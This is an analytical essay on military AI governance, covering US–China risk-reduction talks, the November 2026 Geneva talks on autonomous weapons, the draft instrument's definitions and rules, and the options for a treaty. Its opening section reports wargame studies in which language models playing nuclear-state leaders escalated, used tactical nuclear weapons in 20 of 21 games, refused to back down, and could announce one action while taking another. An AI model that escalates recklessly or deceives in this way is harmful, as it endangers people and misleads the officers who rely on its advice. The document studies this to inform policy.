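
In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. The models chose from actions ranging from surrender through diplomatic protests to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one action but take another. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

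At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing, though some became less violent. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline, which is worrying because real crises often have deadlines.

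Older models had shown similar tendencies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five of them in simulations where one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks notes that research has found some models, including DeepSeek's, to be inclined towards nuclear options.

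These experiments don't show that models are more warlike than people, because no people played the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions and in strategy.

A model playing a game also faces no real consequences, and its training data presumably includes a good deal of fiction and theory about nuclear war. Payne's 95 percent therefore doesn't measure how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real headquarters. Still, his results give officers in both countries a reason not to treat a model's advice in a crisis as neutral. They also suggest a useful subject for the dialogue, since each side would be safer if the other knew how its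 models behave under a deadline.

### Hotlines and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Washington used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Such a warning can't make the other side comply, and nobody can prove that a particular message prevented a war.

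The American and Chinese armed forces have had less success with such calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. An alert about a runaway drone would be useless if the officer receiving it had to wait a day for permission to reply.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a more practical precedent. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships had followed each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres, and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns and missiles at the other side's ships. They also agreed to exchange information about incidents and review the agreement every year. The agreement did not limit their fleets or require inspections. In 1985 John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said that incidents were far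 less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

The agreement worked partly because a captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance. A captain can also see when a drone comes too close, but not whether a person approved its attack. The United States and China could therefore set distances and warning signals for unmanned boats and aircraft without agreeing on anything about the software that controls them.

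### The case against cooperation

Cheating would be hard to detect. A drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can remove the approval step with a software update after an inspector has left. Verification would be possible in principle if states kept records. If 1 percent of strikes had no human approval, inspectors who checked 300 randomly chosen records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this assumes the records are complete and honest, which a rival's may not be. Some measures, such as incident notices, are more practical because they are useful even without inspections.

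The side that delegates decisions to AI may also gain an advantage by acting faster. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. The need for speed is a convincing objection to requiring human approval when there are only seconds to act. A missile that appears 30 kilometres from a ship and flies at 1,000 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds, too soon for an officer to study each interception. The objection is much less convincing for planned strikes. If eight hours pass between detecting a target and hitting it, a two-minute review lengthens the process by less than half a percent. A sensible rule would therefore exempt defences against incoming missiles. Jamming remains the difficult case because it can make approval impossible.

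A third worry is that talks would help the side that is behind, as Trump's remark about not opening up implies. This is a good reason to keep model weights and training methods out of the talks, but not to avoid explaining how an officer approves a strike, since that would do little to improve anyone's models. China may object to such a narrow agenda. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed. Beijing could make its cooperation on safety depend on access to chips.

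War on the Rocks warns that talks can also become an end in themselves, and that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The governments could guard against empty talks by choosing tasks with visible results, such as testing the incident channel every month and recording how long each side takes to answer. Repeated failures would expose a faulty channel before anyone needed it in a crisis. Trump and Xi could agree on such a test at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in December.

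American officials also describe restraint as disarmament. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. He was answering calls to slow AI development, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a slowdown in an essay. Requiring human approval is different, because a country could build the best models in the world as fast as it liked and still require an officer to approve each target. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said, according to The Straits Times, that the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Stanley's phrase would fit better if one side kept its approval step while the other removed it.

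### When restraint is stable

A simple game shows when that danger is real. Two states each decide whether to delegate decisions on the use of force to AI. A state that delegates gains g if the other does not, and loses c to accidents either way. A state that keeps people in control while the other delegates loses l. Each state also loses k if the other delegates, because one side's accidents can hurt both. If neither delegates, both get 0.

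The table gives the payoff to one state, with k = 2. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Formula | Speed pays: c = 3, g = 5, l = 5 | Trust matters: c = 3, g = 1, l = 6 | Accidents are costly: c = 7, g = 1, l = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state delegates | g − c | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Only the rival delegates | −l − k | −7 | −8 | −8 |
| Both delegate | −c − k | −5 | −5 | −9 |

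When speed gives an advantage, each state does better by delegating, whether its rival delegates (−5 against −7) or not (2 against 0). Both therefore delegate and end up with −5, although both would have had 0 if neither had delegated. A promise not to delegate is not enough, because delegating gains a state 2 in either case. The expected penalty has to exceed that gain, so if inspectors would catch only one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed 10.

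When trust matters, a state prefers restraint if its rival is restrained (0 against −2), but prefers to delegate if its rival delegates (−5 against −8). Restraint is better on average only if the state thinks the rival is more than 60 percent likely to hold back. Confidence-building measures could raise that estimate, and a rumour that the rival has removed its approval step could lower it, even if the rumour is false.

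When accidents would do enough harm, each state does better by showing restraint whatever the other does (0 rather than −6 if the other also shows restraint, and −8 rather than −9 if it does not), so neither needs to trust the other. Nuclear launch decisions are probably such a case, which helps to explain why Biden and Xi could agree to keep them under human control without inspections.

Delegation is always the better choice if c is smaller than both g and l, and restraint is always better if c is larger than both. The harm from the rival's accidents, k, doesn't affect a state's own choice, because the state suffers it whether or not it delegates. But k gives each state a reason to help its rival avoid accidents.

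The same two states can be in all three situations at once. An accident may do little harm if it involves a gun that shoots down missiles far from any civilian aircraft, but it may be catastrophic if it involves a system that advises on nuclear retaliation. A single rule for "any military decisions" would therefore be much harder to keep than separate rules for different weapons.

War can also change these payoffs. Suppose the loss from accidents is 7, but the loss from being the only state to hold back rises from 6 to 9 because defeat looks possible. If the rival delegates, delegating (−9) is now better than holding back (−11). A state that had reason to hold back in peacetime whatever its rival did now has reason to do so only if it trusts the rival to hold back too.

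Governments act on their estimate of c, the cost of accidents, not on its true value. If c is 7 but commanders who have never seen the system fail estimate it at 3, they may delegate to it against their own interest. Better testing or learning about a rival's accidents would correct the estimate.

### Practices the two countries could share

Incident notices are the easiest place to start. In a useful notice, a government might report that an unmanned aircraft had lost contact at a certain time and place, that nobody had ordered it to approach the other side's ships, and that its operators were trying to recall it. The government wouldn't have to name the model or explain the fault. But it could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient should check whether the aircraft turns back and whether similar incidents keep happening. The two sides could begin with a short list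 of events that always require a notice, such as an unmanned vehicle crossing an agreed boundary or an attack that no one authorised.

They could also share some test methods without much risk. To find out whether officers check a machine's advice, testers might hide 50 wrong targets among 1,000 and count how many the officers reject. China could learn this method without learning how well American officers did, and using it would make China less likely to attack something by mistake. Sharing tests of dangerous abilities requires more care. A detailed method for measuring whether a model can break into power stations might show a rival how to get a model to do it, and a developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass.

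Each country could disclose which kinds of action always need a person's approval and how senior that person must be. It should not reveal how long approval takes or what its weapons do when they lose contact, because an enemy could use this to time an attack or decide what to jam. The United States already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so it would lose little by explaining its general rules for approval. China would probably have to disclose more new information, and may ask for something in return.

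Records of human decisions would be the best evidence that people are in control, but they would also reveal targets, intelligence sources and the pace of operations. Neither country is likely to hand them over routinely. The two countries could instead agree to keep records in a common format and, after a serious accident, show each other the relevant entry with the secret details removed.

Each side could also give the other a cryptographic hash of every record when it is made, a short code that changes if anyone later alters the file. This would stop a government from inventing an approval after the accident, though it would not prove that an officer had examined the target before clicking "approve". The code would not reveal what the record contains, but the number of codes could reveal the pace of operations unless each side sent one code a day for all its records.

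## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva discussed rules on autonomous weapons that could apply to more than a hundred countries. The talks ended before dawn on 21 November 2026. Governments agreed to write an international instrument by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The draft they will start from covers drones that choose their own targets, but not software such as the Maven Smart System if a person approves each target it proposes.

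### One country can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Governments regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to it. Existing protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

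All 128 parties have to agree to a new protocol. If each were 99 percent likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28 percent (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a Guardian report, says the forum has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. That is slightly overstated, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing leftover explosives in 2003, but they last restricted a type of weapon in the mid-1990s.

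Autonomous weapons have been on the agenda since 2013, when the parties arranged for experts to "discuss the questions" they raise. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, after three years of informal meetings. The review conference of December 2021 failed to start negotiations. Russia did not want to bind itself in advance and the United States preferred a non-binding text, according to Evenimentul Zilei's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont*. In 2023 the parties told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

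The veto and disagreement among governments about whether they need new law have both delayed the talks. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to control them. Russia is right that the law already applies, but the law doesn't specify how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. Equally careful officers in different armies can therefore reach very different answers when they try to obey it.

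On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the experts reached consensus on a report. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

### The conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press). Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted the parties to finish a protocol within a year.

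Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters puts the number at about 100. The 98 may not all be among the convention's 128 parties, because the coalition's counts can include states outside the convention. In August, it said more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the experts' text; 66 of them were parties (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).

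Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Citing Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that delegates got around Russia's veto by talking informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Antena 3, it also told the meeting that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. This gives some support to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks, but it also comes from the American side and doesn't show that the two leaders agreed on the subject.

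Israel opposed binding rules as well. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye also resisted them, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. The Guardian describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol but lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the opponents, so Western states were divided. It also counts China as supportive or open. A protocol may constrain China little, because China has long defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that hardly any exist. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

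After a final dispute over wording, the parties promised to "elaborate" an instrument because some delegations rejected "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters. The experts will report in 2028 and can recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said binding rules were still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

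The word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which was for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). Governments have made progress since then in that they now expect a single instrument and have a draft to begin with. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and Russia has shown that it is willing to.

### What the draft prohibits and what it regulates

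The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description also covers systems whose target parameters a person sets beforehand and systems that only destroy equipment.

The draft prohibits three things:

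- using an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or can't comply with humanitarian law for any other reason;
- using one when its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires;
- directing one at civilians or civilian objects.

States should also not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply with the law, except for the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

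Much of this repeats existing law, as Türkiye stressed. The rule about anticipating effects is the most useful one because it bars a commander from launching a drone, for example, without knowing roughly what it will attack and where. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) asked governments to keep this rule and the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

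The draft permits other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A responsible chain of command must include a person who assesses the legal questions. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for instance by learning during the operation, without a person's involvement. Its operators should be able to deactivate it, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. States should review its legality, test it realistically and train its users, including to resist automation bias.

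Limits on how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets matter because the risk of a mistake grows with time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees for a military one, and that 50 civilian vehicles pass beneath it each hour. The chance of at least one mistake is about 5 percent in one hour and 39 percent in ten. The same drone could search for much longer on a road that civilians don't use.

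None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. Many use "should" instead of "must", so even a binding instrument with this wording would leave states considerable freedom. The experts changed and cut the text between December and September. The adopted report still includes a requirement for human judgement and control, but the details may change again by 2028.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A truck or a bridge becomes a military target only because of how someone uses it, which a sensor may not be able to recognise. This would significantly restrict what armies can do, which is probably why it isn't in the draft.

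### A searching drone and a targeting program

The draft covers, for example, a drone that an officer sends to search an area of ten by ten kilometres for artillery, and that finds a gun and attacks it without contacting anyone. It falls within the draft because the officer chooses only the category of target, while the drone selects the particular gun. The officer could still use it legally after limiting the area and time, provided that the drone can distinguish guns from civilian vehicles and that the officer can anticipate its effects.

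Jamming wouldn't necessarily make the drone illegal either. The draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a jammed drone that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself after an hour. That makes the rule easier for armies to accept, but it doesn't protect anyone the drone wrongly attacks before then.

A decision-support system that finds the same gun, recommends a strike and waits for an officer to click "approve" falls outside the draft's definition because a person intervenes before the attack. This is true whether the officer studies the images for an hour or approves the recommendation after ten seconds. The draft's rules on testing, training and automation bias don't apply to such a system, although existing humanitarian law does.

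In September, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave a reading that complicates both cases. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or primary function. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. The table applies his reading to four cases, and its answers are interpretations rather than rulings.

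| System | Who chooses the target | Does the draft cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot picks a truck and software steers the last stretch | The pilot | No, unless the drone can also choose targets alone |
| An officer identifies a formation of six tanks and the drone attacks one of them | The officer chooses the group, the drone the tank | Apparently not |
| A drone searches an area for any artillery | The drone | Yes |
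| Software proposes a target and an officer approves it | The officer, at least formally | No, unless it can also attack without approval |

The first case includes the guidance software that Ukrainian drone pilots use. The exception in the last case could matter for targeting programs used at headquarters. If such a program is connected to weapons and a commander can turn off the approval step in a menu, it is arguably already capable of attacking alone. A government could reply that the program has that capability only after someone changes the setting. The draft would be clearer if it settled this question, since an army could otherwise turn the approval step on and off during a war.

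The word "identify" may leave another gap in the definition. Governments argued over it for months, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers worried about its return. The American definition in Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon select and engage targets. Requiring a weapon to identify targets as well narrows the definition, so a government could argue that a weapon isn't autonomous if a person first identified the possible targets and the weapon only chose among them.

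The draft also does not address the main worry in the campaign against Iran, which was whether reviewers had enough time to check Maven's proposals. A treaty based on it could regulate every drone that searches for targets without giving those reviewers more time.

### Declarations, summits and resolutions

Non-binding agreements can cover such software more easily because governments risk less by accepting them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. That year the Netherlands and South Korea also began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

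| Agreement | Who joined | What they promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Responsible military use of AI, in line with international law | Russia, which was not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, including the United States, Britain and France | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing, training, and the ability to deactivate systems | China and Russia |
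| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | Human involvement in the use of force, and human control over nuclear weapons decisions | China and Russia |
| Declaration of A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command | The United States and China |

The trend is discouraging, since both leading AI powers supported the first summit's promises, only one supported the second's, and neither supported the third's. This may be partly because the promises became more specific, although the American government also changed over the same period. The Political Declaration probably has the most practical content, because a defence ministry can turn a promise to test systems or train operators into an order. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and a signatory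 that ignores it faces no penalty.

UN General Assembly resolutions have much wider support. In 2025, 156 states backed one that asked the CCW parties to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument in the Assembly's disarmament committee. These resolutions aren't binding either, so voting for one commits a state to very little. In Geneva, only about 100 states support binding rules. The gap suggests that several dozen governments like the idea of negotiations more than the likely result, though some of them don't belong to the CCW.

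### Many members or the strongest ones

The case for wide membership is that the technology won't stay with the great powers, as the spread of Iran's Shahed drone suggests. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. Common rules could also influence manufacturers in countries outside the treaty. A company that wants to sell drones to a hundred member states has a reason to include a time limit and a way to switch them off, and other customers may then get the same features.

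The objection to a treaty is that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons on a large scale might not join. New Zealand, for example, could accept every prohibition without making anyone in Ukraine safer. A member at war with a non-member would also face pressure to abandon the rules, particularly if it was losing.

Which argument is stronger depends on the share of wrongful attacks committed by states that join a strict treaty. Suppose the treaty prevents half of its members' wrongful attacks, while weak guidelines that every state accepts prevent a tenth of everyone's. If members commit 10 percent of the attacks, the treaty prevents 5 percent of the total and the guidelines prevent 10 percent. If the weapons spread and the members' share rises to 40 percent, the treaty prevents 20 percent and the guidelines still prevent 10 percent. In this example, the treaty prevents more attacks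 than the guidelines if its members commit more than a fifth of the total.

Governments can pursue both guidelines and a treaty. But diplomats have limited time, and a government that has signed weak guidelines can use them as a reason to refuse a treaty.

### A treaty outside the forum

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers think states should be ready to leave the consensus forum. Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside it before. When CCW members could agree only on limited restrictions on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to conclude a complete ban on anti-personnel mines within about a year, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions that ended with a treaty conference in Dublin in May 2008 (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster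 Munitions' *Final Document* (2008)).

The landmine ban had an effect even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, members destroyed tens of millions of them, and the United States hardly used them for decades. The ban worked less well once its members felt threatened. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the treaty because Russia was not bound by it and they feared an attack. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

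Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. Many armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, but autonomy is becoming more useful as jamming spreads. A mine is also an object that a government can count and destroy, while autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that is otherwise legal under the treaty. A complete ban would probably lose members in the first serious crisis. Rules that permit autonomous attacks on tanks and ships but prohibit them against people might last longer, since members would give up less of their defence.

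The supporters have enough votes to open negotiations in the General Assembly, where they don't need Russia's consent. The 163 states that backed the October resolution make up 84 percent of its members. But a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted binding rules softened their position in the final hours in Geneva because they feared leaving with nothing. A government with that fear is unlikely to leave the forum unless it knows that others will follow.

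Supporters of a stronger treaty could therefore prepare to negotiate it elsewhere while the experts work towards 2028. They could agree on a host, voting rules and a date after which they would move the talks. Russia says discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain also prefers the present forum. Both would have more reason to compromise if the alternative to a weak protocol were a stronger treaty written without them, although Russia might decide it could ignore either.
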